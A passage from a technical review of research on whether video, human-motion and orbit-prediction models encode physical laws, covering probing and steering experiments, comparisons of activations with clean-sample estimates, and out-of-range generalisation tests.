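(One clip in 52 is 1.9%, so the 1.7% must come from a different number of clips.)

The push to the left never sent a ball to the right, so scrambled motion does not explain the reversals. But the pushes were disruptive. When the researchers pushed Open-Sora's left-rolling balls further left, only a third still clearly rolled left. The software could not classify the rest, a category that includes vertical movement and badly degraded pictures. The researchers also tested reversals only from left to right. Even so, this is stronger evidence that a model uses what a probe finds than Joseph and colleagues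 obtained for V-JEPA 2, where the only check was another probe.

It is less clear what the push changes. Because it acts on each position separately, it may work like a faint drawing of a ball on the right-hand side of the later frames, much as the edits that moved objects in Stable Diffusion worked on layout. If so, a reversal shows that the generator uses a record of where the ball will be, but not necessarily a record of its velocity.

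A push with no spatial layout would be better evidence for velocity. Kneifl and colleagues tried one. They fitted a probe to activations averaged over all positions, then applied the probe's direction at every position. Weak pushes had no clear effect, and strong ones smeared the picture before the ball changed course, probably because the ball occupies few positions and most of the push lands on the background. In one comparison, averaging preserved only about 3% of the signal's squared strength.

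Another possible obstacle is that a few activations are far larger than the rest. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) describes one in a small version of Wan 2.1 whose peak is 59 times the mean. Adjusting it improved the video, whereas adjusting an ordinary activation had little effect or made the video worse. Steering that treats all activations alike may therefore miss the ones that can improve the video.

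The researchers found no way to change speed, momentum or gravity in the video by pushing on the generator's activations. A probe with separate weights for each position needs weights for 32,760 positions in Wan, and 200 clips are too few to fit it well for these quantities. They suggest pushing only on the area around the ball, but this would require tracking the ball while the generator is still drawing it. So far, the evidence that these generators use physical quantities covers only whether a ball rolls left or right.

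### Running the generator backwards

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati and colleagues looked for physical plausibility in smaller versions of Wan and CogVideoX and in a third generator, LTX-Video. Instead of adding random noise to a video, they ran the generator in reverse. In normal use, each step of length Δt moves the latent Z towards a clean video in a direction v that the network computes. Starting from an existing video, the researchers retraced these steps:

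Z(earlier) = Z(later) − Δt × v(Z(later)).

This reversal is approximate, because an exact one would use the direction at the earlier point, which is still unknown. After 100 steps, the researchers reached a pattern of noise from which the generator reproduced the video with only minor flaws. They recorded the generator's activations along the way, averaged them over all positions and fitted a linear probe at each layer to separate possible from impossible videos.

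The probes on Wan classified 81.27% of videos correctly across IntPhys and a similar test, InfLevel, compared with 71.36% for probes on the large V-JEPA 2. Both figures are averages over layers, which favours Wan. Joseph and colleagues found V-JEPA 2 near 50% on IntPhys for the first third of its layers, and a network that scored 50% there and 85% in every later layer would average about 73%. Some of the gap may therefore arise because probes can read plausibility from earlier layers in Wan, rather than because Wan's best layer encodes it better. On the harder IntPhys 2 videos, the generators had no lead, and all the networks scored between about 55 and 68%.

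Plausibility was readable at almost every stage between noise and clean video. However, the reversed path starts from the finished video, and the noise at its end still contains nearly all of that video in scrambled form. The result therefore doesn't mean that the generator determines the physics early in generation.

When the researchers used 20 steps instead of 100, accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, although the generator could still reproduce the video with only slightly lower quality. They conclude that the physical signal depends on the exact path from noise to video. But Kneifl and colleagues departed from that path by adding random noise, and they could still read speed and gravity. A simpler explanation is that coarse steps produce latents unlike those the network was trained on, so it processes them poorly.

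The reversed path also allowed probes to read physical quantities. In a simple two-dimensional simulation of a thrown ball, probes recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly from all three generators. For starting velocity, the R² was 0.88 in Wan and at least 0.99 in the other two.

### Readable layers and sensitive layers

Esmati and colleagues then disturbed the generators one layer at a time by regenerating a plausible clip with noise added to that layer's activations. They scaled the noise to the activations' normal spread. They ran the result backwards and used a probe to score how much less plausible it had become.

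The layers most sensitive to noise were not the ones where a linear probe could most easily read plausibility. In Wan, plausibility was easiest to read around layer 22 of 30, but noise did the most damage in the first nine layers. In CogVideoX, it was easiest to read around layer 21 of 30, and the first few layers were the most sensitive. In LTX-Video, it was easiest to read around layer 17 of 28, and layers near both ends were sensitive. The researchers infer that the network establishes physical structure early and only later puts it into a form a linear probe can read.

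A more ordinary explanation for much of this is that noise in an early layer passes through every later layer, so it can damage anything in the video. The experiment did not compare the loss of plausibility with a loss of sharpness or colour, and the probe used to assess the results may score a badly drawn clip as an impossible one. The mismatch shows that the best layer for reading plausibility need not be the one where adding noise has the largest effect, but it is only weak evidence that early layers specialise in physics.

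Kneifl and colleagues could read motion from the first few layers to the last, but the steering experiments they report intervened at layer 21 of 40 in Wan, layer 3 of 42 in CogVideoX and layer 16 of 57 in Open-Sora. As in Othello networks, a change probably works only if it is made before the network has finished using the information.

### Do generators do better than encoders?

Kneifl and colleagues cite Punzo and colleagues as finding the opposite, that V-JEPA ranks ahead of the generators. That ranking holds with attentive probes but not with linear ones. The table shows the percentage of IntPhys 2 scenes or Minimal Video Pairs that each probe got entirely right, using the best layer of each network.

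| Network | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | Minimal Video Pairs, linear | Minimal Video Pairs, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

V-JEPA leads on Minimal Video Pairs with the attentive probe, but VideoMAE leads on IntPhys 2. With linear probes, LTX-Video is first on one test and close to first on the other. The IntPhys 2 differences are small, since the test set has 51 scenes and VideoMAE's nine-point lead over V-JEPA amounts to about five of them. Punzo and colleagues conclude that no type of network is best overall.

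The type of probe probably explains much of the disagreement with Esmati and colleagues, who used only linear probes. A generator may represent plausibility in a form that a linear probe can read as a weighted sum, while an encoder retains details of place and time that an attentive probe can combine. The choice of generator also matters, since Punzo and colleagues tested only LTX-Video, and Wan had the highest average in the other experiment.

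The short clips could also have lowered LTX-Video's scores. Punzo and colleagues gave every network 16 frames, whereas Esmati and colleagues gave LTX-Video 97. Because the autoencoder merges neighbouring frames, a short clip leaves the generator with very few latent frames. LTX-Video clearly depends on frame order, since shuffling the video cut its attentive score on Minimal Video Pairs by 49 points, the largest drop for any network.

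All these tests use staged violations, which are easier to classify than the errors in ordinary generated videos. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) probed a small CogVideoX model with clips from seven other generators. People had rated the clips for physical common sense. A linear probe ranked a plausible clip above an implausible one about 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Probes fitted on clips from one generator and tested on clips from another averaged only 54%, compared with 61% when both sets came from the same generator.

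Tang and colleagues used this weak signal by training a small network on the activations to score unfinished videos for physical plausibility. Dropping low-scoring candidates early produced videos as physically consistent as finishing four and choosing the best, in 37% less time. With a larger CogVideoX, they also adjusted the noisy latent at each step to raise the score, which substantially improved physical consistency. The improvement is not evidence that the generator itself uses a representation of plausibility, because the adjustment changes the generator's input and could improve the video in other ways.

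### Plausibility in the compressed latent

Esmati and colleagues argue that the generator constructs the plausibility signal, because a linear probe on the compressed latent scored 50%. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani tested whether the signal was absent from the latent. He compressed the 360 videos in the IntPhys development set with Wan 2.1's autoencoder and fitted several linear readouts to the latents. None ranked the possible video above the impossible one in more than 55% of pairs, even when the readouts kept every latent frame separate and divided the picture into a 4-by-4 grid.

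Ghorbani then replaced each value in the grid with the size of its change from the previous latent frame, ignoring whether it rose or fell. A weighted sum of these sizes ranked 77.9% of pairs correctly, and adding the original grid values raised this to 79.6%. In 1,000 repetitions with shuffled labels, the same readout never did as well.

A simple case shows why averaging the latent hid the signal. Suppose a grid cell has the value 1 when it contains an object and 0 when it does not. Let b be its value before a certain moment and let a be its value afterward, and suppose nothing could have carried the object in or out.

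| Event | b | a | Average | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object stays (possible) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell stays empty (possible) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Object vanishes (impossible) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Object appears (impossible) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The average is the same for both impossible events and lies between the averages for the possible ones, so no cut-off separates possible from impossible. Keeping the frames separate doesn't help a linear probe, because the answer depends on how two values combine. A linear probe could not read disc colour in Othello for the same reason. The size of the change, |a − b|, does separate the possible events from the impossible ones.

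In real videos, objects also move and change the picture in ways physics allows, so the separation is far from perfect. The grid matters because an impossible event affects only part of the picture. When Ghorbani averaged over the whole picture before measuring the changes, the score fell to 57.4%.

The compressed latent therefore contains the signal, and no layer of the generator can contain more information about plausibility than the latent and the prompt together. But the generator probably makes that information much easier to use. Ghorbani's best readout classified only 62.1% of single videos correctly, while Esmati and colleagues obtained 81.27% from Wan, although their figure also includes InfLevel.

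The same reasoning applies to gravity. A linear probe recovers little of it from the clean latent, but the latent contains the ball's path, so a program could decode the video, fit a parabola to that path and calculate g. Wan and CogVideoX transform this scattered information so that a linear probe can recover gravity at the ball's position. That can satisfy the "learned" condition for a world model. Plausibility meets the condition only if the size of the change between frames is too complicated to count as a simple function of the latent.

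## Human-motion generators: a test of hidden knowledge

The subtitle of *The Invisible Hand of Physics* suggests that video diffusion models "know more than they show". Esmati and colleagues meant that probes can read physical plausibility from the activations of models whose videos break physical laws. If a generator's activations contain correct physics that its output lacks, engineers could use that information to catch bad samples early, and judging the model by its output alone would underestimate it.

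The video experiments do not establish this. Esmati and colleagues probed activations for existing test videos, so they did not check whether a generator represents the right physics while it produces an impossible clip. Like Kneifl and colleagues, they also compared the activations with the model's input rather than with its clean-sample estimate. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani compared activations with that estimate in models that generate human movement. He expected to find hidden knowledge but found almost none.

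### Physics from joint positions

A text-to-motion model turns a sentence such as "a person jumps forward" into an animated skeleton. Ghorbani tested two versions of MDM, the model introduced in *Human Motion Diffusion Model* (2022), with 50 and 1,000 denoising steps. He also tested the model from *MotionDiffuse* (2022). MDM predicts the clean motion directly, while MotionDiffuse predicts the noise. Subtracting that noise and rescaling the result gives an estimate of the clean motion. Each motion lasts six seconds and has 120 frames. The models represent each frame with 263 numbers, including joint positions, joint rotations and whether each foot touches the ground.

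These models learned from recordings of people and contain no physics simulator, so the bodies they generate sometimes hover. When the models are given ordinary captions, about 4 to 5% of frames from the 50-step MDM and 9 to 10% from the 1,000-step MDM show an unsupported body that barely falls, compared with 0.09% of frames in real recordings.

Joint positions are enough to calculate the physics of a motion, and the same formulas work on the finished motion and on the clean-sample estimate at any step. A frame counts as flight if neither foot touches the ground. For balance, Ghorbani used a standard formula from biomechanics that allows for the body's speed:

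p = c + v/√(g/h),

where c is the position of the centre of mass seen from above, v is its horizontal velocity, h is its height and g is 9.81 m/s². If the centre of mass is 1 metre high and moves at 1 metre per second, p lies 32 cm ahead of it. The balance score is the distance from p to the edge of the area spanned by the feet on the ground, and it is positive when p lies inside.

To find how fast a jumping body falls, Ghorbani fitted a parabola to the height of its centre of mass while it was in the air:

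height = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t², fall rate = −2a₂.

In a real jump, the body accelerates downward at about 9.81 m/s². Ghorbani classified jumps below 2 m/s² as floating and excluded them from the fall-rate results. The remaining MDM jumps have roughly the right acceleration on average, but they vary much more than real ones, with a standard deviation of 2.24 m/s² compared with 0.7 to 1.0 m/s² for real jumps.

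### Why a better probe score is not hidden knowledge

At each denoising step, the network receives a noisy motion x and a text u, and computes activations a at some layer. MDM's later layers then compute the clean-sample estimate e from a and x. Let y be a property of the final motion, such as its balance at a certain frame, and let I(y; z) measure how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about y. Since computation cannot add information about y,

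I(y; e) ≤ I(y; a, x) ≤ I(y; x, u).

The estimate therefore cannot contain more information about the final motion than the activations and the noisy input contain together. (In MotionDiffuse the text enters every layer, so u belongs in the middle term too.) The activations could still contain information that the estimate lacks, because later layers may discard it. But a probe can also do better on the activations when the estimate contains the same information in a form that is harder for the probe to use.

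Suppose a person stands on one foot that is 10 cm wide, and p lies s cm to the right of the foot's midline. The distance from p to the nearer side of the foot is 5 − |s|. If one activation equals |s|, a linear probe can recover this distance perfectly. If the estimate gives s itself, and left and right are equally common, a linear readout does no better than guessing the average distance, even though s determines the distance exactly.

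*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) describes the same effect with encrypted messages. The messages contain information about an opponent's plans, but a reader can use it only after decrypting them, even though decryption adds no information.

To find out whether a layer contains hidden knowledge, researchers have to measure what it adds to the estimate:

gain = R²(estimate + layer) − R²(estimate).

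Both scores must come from the same family of readouts, tuned in the same way. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed this measure for language networks because comparing separate scores for a layer and for the word itself can mislead. A layer might encode a word's part of speech only where the word alone leaves it ambiguous. That layer would score worse than the word, even though it supplies the information the word lacks.

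In theory the gain cannot be negative, since a readout can ignore the layer. But with limited data, the extra inputs can make predictions worse. Ghorbani therefore had the combined readout use only the estimate when that worked better on a separate set of prompts.

### Balance and flight

Ghorbani generated 6,000 motions with the two versions of MDM and 3,000 with MotionDiffuse, all from the same 250 prompts. Few of them contained jumps, so he added 2,940 motions per model from 245 prompts about jumping, hopping, leaping and skipping. He recorded all eight layers at six points during denoising and tested every readout on prompts he had not used to fit it.

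The usual comparison seemed to reveal hidden knowledge. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on the best layer of the 50-step MDM predicted the final motion's balance with an R² of 0.838. Balance calculated from the clean-sample estimate had an R² of 0.783, and a linear readout of the estimate's 263 numbers had 0.723. The probe on the layer also predicted flight better.

Ghorbani then tuned linear readouts and small neural networks for both the layer and the estimate. He also gave the estimate's readout quantities calculated from the estimate's joints, such as balance and foot height. The table shows the results at the same point in denoising. The flight score is the probability that a readout ranks a random frame in flight higher than a random frame on the ground, and the other scores are R².

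| Quantity | Model | Estimate | Layer | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | MDM, 50 steps | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.000 |
| Balance | MDM, 1,000 steps | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.777 | −0.002 |
| Balance | MotionDiffuse | 0.823 | 0.700 | 0.823 | 0.000 |
| Flight | MDM, 50 steps | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 | −0.004 |
| Flight | MDM, 1,000 steps | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.935 | 0.000 |
| Flight | MotionDiffuse | 0.943 | 0.905 | 0.939 | −0.004 |
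| Fall rate of jumps | MDM, 50 steps | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 | 0.077 |
| Fall rate of jumps | MDM, 1,000 steps | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.363 | 0.076 |
| Fall rate of jumps | MotionDiffuse | 0.365 | 0.326 | 0.390 | 0.025 |

The layer's advantage disappeared for balance and flight. When Ghorbani tried every layer, none added more than 0.007. The calculated quantities don't favour the estimate unfairly, because they are fixed functions of it and add no information. Without them, MDM's estimate and layer perform about equally.

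With only linear readouts, adding a layer's activations helps slightly, by up to 0.02 in MDM and by 0.05 to 0.07 in MotionDiffuse. Some of this information is therefore in a simpler form in the activations than in the estimate, so balance could still meet the "emergent" condition for a world model without being hidden knowledge.

To check that the method could detect a real gain, Ghorbani planted signals of different strengths in the layer. He mixed the errors left by the estimate's readout with noise and added the result to the activations along a random direction. The weakest signal was just strong enough to raise R² by 0.005 with the best possible linear readout. The method measured a gain of 0.013 from this signal, compared with 0.000 from the unmodified layer.

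For flight, the overall score was already close to its maximum, so even a signal four times as large barely changed it. Ghorbani therefore also compared motions from the same prompt at the same frame, which removes any credit for recognising that a prompt calls for a jump halfway through. On this measure, the weakest planted signal raised the score by 0.018, while the real layer lowered it by 0.008.

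### The fall rate of jumps

The fall rate is the only clear exception. In the 50-step MDM, adding a layer's activations to the readout's input raised R² from 0.351 to 0.428, and any layer from the fourth to the eighth gave a similar gain. The gain was still 0.069 in the 92% of falling frames where the estimate already showed the body in the air, so the layer was not just revealing where a jump would occur. Giving the readout the model's encoding of the prompt did not remove the gain. A small network that read the whole motion instead of one frame at a time still did better with the layer than with the estimate.

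The gain shrinks during denoising. In both versions of MDM it was 0.043 at 40% of the way through, below 0.02 at 60% and indistinguishable from zero at 80%. It must vanish by the end, when the estimate becomes the final motion. MDM's activations thus contain information about the fall rate before Ghorbani could read it from the estimate, but this gap between knowledge and output is temporary.

One possible reason is that an early estimate partly averages the motions the model might still produce, and averaging jumps with slightly different timing would distort their arcs. Ghorbani did not identify the computation responsible or test whether steering the activations would change how fast a body falls.

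The gain is also modest. Measurement noise in the fall rate limits R² to about 0.81 to 0.91, so the layer closed only 14 to 17% of the gap between the estimate's score and that limit. The evidence from MotionDiffuse is weaker. Its gain was 0.025 at first, but when Ghorbani refitted the readouts twice with different random choices, the gains were 0.022 and zero.

### How small training sets reverse the comparison

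Ghorbani's pilot study, with 64 prompts, had pointed the other way. The balance calculated from the estimate predicted the final balance better than the best layer did, with an R² of 0.832 against 0.814. He later showed how this comparison depends on the number of training prompts:

| Training prompts | Balance calculated from the estimate | Linear probe on the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.78 | 0.553 |
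| 52 | 0.78 | 0.744 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.798 |
| About 200 | 0.78 | 0.838 |

The calculated balance has only a multiplier and an offset to fit, so 13 prompts are enough. The probe has 512 weights to fit and overtakes the calculated balance somewhere between 52 and 100 prompts. With 52 prompts, a researcher would therefore conclude that the layer contains less information than the calculated balance, but with 200 they would conclude the opposite about the same model.

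Tuned readouts also depend on the amount of data. For balance, the estimate's lead over the layer shrank from 0.081 with 50 prompts to 0.026 with 200, so the layer might match the estimate with more prompts. The gain from adding the layer stayed within 0.003 of zero at every sample size. But for the fall rate in the 1,000-step MDM, the gain was about 0.02 with 50 or 100 prompts and 0.076 with 192, so a smaller study could have missed most of it.

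Video experiments with IntPhys or simulated balls also rely on only a few hundred clips, so they face the same risk.

### What this means for video generators

The argument about information applies to any diffusion model, so a high probe score alone is not evidence of hidden knowledge in a video generator either. Nobody has measured what a video generator's activations add to its clean-sample estimate. Tang and colleagues also used the noisy latent as their baseline. At the noise level where Kneifl and colleagues read gravity accurately from Wan's activations, the clean-sample estimate might already show the ball's arc clearly enough for tracking software to calculate gravity.

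The test is feasible. In *PhysTrace*, Yoo, Jung and colleagues (2026) extracted the clean-sample estimate from the video generators Wan 2.1 and Cosmos-Predict2. They started from blends of a possible and an impossible version of the same scene, and measured at each step which version the estimate was closer to. They did not compare the estimates with activations. Ghorbani proposes tracking a falling object in generated videos and predicting its fall rate from both the estimates and the activations.

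The human-motion results do not settle what such a test would find in a video generator. A video generator's estimate is a compressed latent, which is much harder to read than a list of joint positions. The fall rate is the quantity most like those probed in video, and it was the only one for which the activations added information beyond the estimate. Video generators may well show a similar temporary gain.

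The closest comparison outside human motion comes from diffusion models that plan a car's path. Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, found that in three of four settings, selecting paths with probes on first-step activations gave better final paths than selecting them by the true quality of the previewed path. But they did not train a readout on the preview, which might contain clues to the final path that its quality score doesn't capture.

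Ghorbani recommends five checks before concluding that a generator contains hidden knowledge:

- Read the clean-sample estimate as carefully as the activations, report what each layer adds to it, and plant a signal to confirm that the method would detect a gain.
- Compare samples that share a prompt or scene, and repeat the comparison with different amounts of training data.
- Try simple transformations of the input before concluding that it lacks a property, such as the size of the change between frames in Wan's latent.
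- Find out what makes the quantity vary. In the main set of motions, at least three-quarters of the frames with a measured fall rate came from floating bodies, so predicting "gravity" mostly meant telling floating from falling.
- Before using a probe to stop bad samples early, compare it with a score calculated from the estimate, and work out how much a perfect detector would save.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, independently argues that a probe should be judged against what simple information already predicts, and applies this to Othello. A baseline that uses who placed each disc but ignores later flips classifies 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty. The linear probe for those labels did worse, so it gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. For the labels "mine", "yours" and empty, the baseline reaches only 81%, well below the linear probe, so the case for an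 internal Othello board survives this stricter comparison.

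## Colliding balls and orbiting planets: accurate prediction without the law

A generator can represent a ball's speed and still lack a rule that works at every speed. Suppose every ball in the training videos moves at a constant speed between 1 and 4. If the first frames of a new video show a ball moving at 6, a network that has learned the law of inertia will keep it at 6, while one that copies the most similar training video will slow it to about 4. Both networks predict well inside the training range, so researchers have to test speeds outside it to tell them apart.

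### Errors inside and outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran this test on video diffusion models that they trained from scratch, except for the autoencoder. They used a two-dimensional simulator to generate up to 3 million videos for each of three scenarios: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball falling along an arc. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's velocity, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video.

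The training balls had speeds of 1 to 4 and radii of 0.7 to 1.5, in a scene 10 units wide. To test outside these ranges, the researchers used speeds below 0.8 or from 4.5 to 6, radii not seen in training, or both. They tracked the balls in the generated videos and averaged the absolute difference between their velocities and the correct ones. The table gives this error for the ball moving at constant speed.

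| Source of the video | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 310 million weights | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| Model with 89.5 million weights | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, fine-tuned | 0.051 | 0.908 |
| True video | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| True video, compressed and restored by an autoencoder | 0.010 | 0.011 |

The last two rows show that neither the tracking nor the compression explains the failure. Stable Video Diffusion had learned from internet videos before the researchers fine-tuned it on the simulated balls, so earlier training on real scenes did not solve the problem either.

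More data and larger models reduced the errors only inside the range. Outside it, the error of the 89.5-million-weight model was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million. A model with 456 million weights did no better. In the collision scenario, the researchers also gave the model the starting state as numbers or as a written description. The numbers slightly increased the errors outside the range, and the descriptions increased them considerably.

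The model filled gaps within the range more easily. When the training speeds covered only 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, balls that started at a speed in between sped up or slowed down towards one of those ranges. With a narrower gap, the model kept most of them at the right speed. In collisions, it predicted missing combinations of speeds well if the training data surrounded them, but badly if they lay beyond the edge of the data.

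These results show that the models do not apply inertia at every speed, but not that they fail to represent speed. In the training videos, every ball keeps its speed and no ball moves faster than 4. A model may learn both regularities, which conflict only outside the training range. Kang and colleagues judged the models only by their output. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that probes can read velocity from larger generators, even on videos from this same simulator.

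### Copying the nearest training case

Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate similar training examples instead of applying general rules. In one experiment, they trained a model on balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4 and tested it on slower balls. The generated balls moved too fast. When the training set also contained mirrored copies of the videos, some slow balls suddenly reversed direction.

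The researchers suggest that the reversed videos were the closest match for a slow ball, but they cannot have been the closest in velocity. A ball moving right at speed 1 differs by 1.5 from the slowest rightward training ball and by 3.5 from the slowest leftward one, so copying the nearest velocity would speed the ball up rather than reverse it. The reversals show that the training examples influence the output in ways that violate physics, but the model must copy them more loosely than by matching the nearest velocity.

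To find out which features matter most, the researchers tested them in conflicting pairs. For example, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it the first frames of a video of a blue ball. In all 1,400 tests of this pair, the model kept the colour but changed the ball into a square immediately after the given frames. Comparing every pair showed that the model was most likely to keep colour, followed by size, velocity and shape.

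This order probably reflects how many pixels each change affects. Recolouring a ball alters its whole surface, while turning it into a square alters only the corners. The researchers tested this with rings and balls, where changing the shape also means filling or emptying the centre. The model then no longer always preserved colour, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring. The model also had only a weak preference between size and velocity when both varied continuously, and it usually preserved both.

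If every blue object in a training set is a square, the data cannot determine whether blue objects must be squares. The experiment shows which of two regularities the model follows when the training data fit both, and more varied data could rule out the wrong one.

### New combinations of familiar objects

Variety did help in a second set of experiments, in which objects such as balls, bars and jars fell and hit one another. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, giving 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of these and held back 10 for testing. Ten people judged whether the generated videos obeyed physical laws.

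| Weights in the model | Combinations in training | Judged abnormal, familiar combinations | Judged abnormal, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

The six combinations in the smallest set already included every pair of object types, so the model had seen all the two-object interactions it needed, but it still failed on most new scenes. Each combination had 100,000 videos, so the larger sets had more videos as well as more variety. Variety is more likely to have caused the improvement, because the model trained on six combinations already did well on new videos of those six.

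A larger model also helped here, but it made no difference to predictions at unfamiliar speeds. New combinations reuse familiar parts, and the training data can cover most of the ways to arrange them, whereas data limited to speeds below 4 never includes a ball moving at 6.

### A pendulum that swings more slowly when it swings wider

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, obtained a more favourable result with six existing video generators. They added small adapters to the generators and trained the adapters on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling shaken by an earthquake. The training objective rewarded accurate video and included no physical equation.

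The most demanding test concerns the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth. For small swings, this period hardly depends on how far the pendulum swings. For a larger starting angle θ, in radians, it grows:

T(θ) = T₀(1 + θ²/16 + …),

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing. The period at 60° is 7.1% longer than at 10°. The training videos contain little evidence of this effect, which accounts for 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement.

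The researchers released the lamp at angles of up to 60° with no earthquake. When they first supplied two seconds of correct motion, five of the six generators reproduced the longer period. From a single frame, only Wan 2.2 did so, with three of four random seeds. HunyuanVideo's lamp stayed frozen at 60° from a single frame but swung normally after the two seconds of motion. The researchers infer that a generator can learn a law and still fail to apply it because it gets the state of the scene wrong.

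The two-second introduction weakens this evidence. Pendulums of the lengths used in training take about 1.8 to 2.5 seconds to complete a small swing, so the introduction shows most of a cycle and a generator could just continue the rhythm. Wan's success from one frame is harder to explain this way. Swinging objects in Wan's original training videos may have helped, although none of the six generators could produce a normal swing before the researchers trained the adapters.

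Stable Video Diffusion's poor result shows that earlier training on real videos does not guarantee success outside the range. But Wan's result suggests that some large generators may not fail the way small models trained on a narrow set of videos do.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs other kinds of motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned the force that explains them.

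The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the coordinates of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, and each bin was treated as a word in the model's vocabulary. On new solar systems, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999 and were clearly better than repeating each planet's last position.

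In Newton's mechanics, the state is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer relies on the state when learning a new task from a few examples, rather than looking for the state in its activations. Many rules can fit a small dataset, and a learner's tendency to favour some of them is its inductive bias.

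Their test, the inductive bias probe, is easiest to follow in a simpler case that they also studied. A walker starts at the first of five positions on a line, and a network trained on lists of moves predicts the next move. The lists "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at the second position. The test then has four steps:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small dataset of move lists with the labels of their final positions.
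2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset, then have it label new lists.
3. Repeat this with 100 datasets, starting each time from the original network.
4. Measure how often lists that end at the same position get the same label, and how often lists that end at different positions get different labels.

A network that identifies the position and learns a label for it should treat the two example lists alike in every round. A network that relies on something else, such as the last move, will often treat them differently.

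An orbit's state is continuous, so the researchers replaced the labels with random weighted sums of the state. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer on 100 examples each and compared their predictions with those of a simple model given the true state. The transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. Its inductive bias therefore did not match Newton's description of the system.

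For Othello, the test gives one score for treating identical boards alike and another for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.703 and 0.624, while an untrained one scored 0.708 and 0.843. Training improved neither score, although the edits by Nanda and colleagues show that such networks can use an internal board to choose moves. A network can therefore have a world model in the sense used here and still not build on it during fine-tuning.

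Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards with the same legal moves. In every design they tested, the fine-tuned networks were more likely to confuse two different boards if both allowed the same moves. This grouping makes sense for a network trained only to predict moves, but it does not help with a new task that depends on the rest of the board.

### Newton's law and the formulas that replaced it

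The researchers also fine-tuned the orbit transformer to predict gravitational force. They first used the planets of our solar system and gave the transformer the correct force at 1% of the points. It predicted the forces poorly, while a simple model that received the true state predicted them well.

They then fine-tuned the transformer on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated one-planet systems. They used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for five separate samples of solar systems. In the table, m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them.

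| Source | Force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | F ∝ m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, but three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, so if m₁ is in solar masses, 2.19m₁ is nearly zero and the formula for sample 2 gives about 0.54 for every planet.

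Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But symbolic regression returns a formula even when no short formula fits well, so the five formulas are better evidence that the predictions follow no simple rule than that the transformer contains five laws. The failure to recover Newton's law still reflects the transformer rather than the search, since the same search recovered the law in every sample from the model that received the true state.

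Part of the task was also impossible to solve from the orbits alone. A planet's path around a much heavier star does not depend on the planet's own mass, but the force on it does. The researchers partly made up for this by supplying the force at two points of each test orbit. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements depend on both masses. The recovered formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ. Here the force at least weakens with distance, but far too quickly. Doubling the distance from 5 to 10 would cut the force about 148-fold instead of fourfold.

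### Three changes to the training

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the transformer failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set up its training. Liu's team made three changes and tested them on simpler data, in which one planet orbits a fixed star that always has the same mass.

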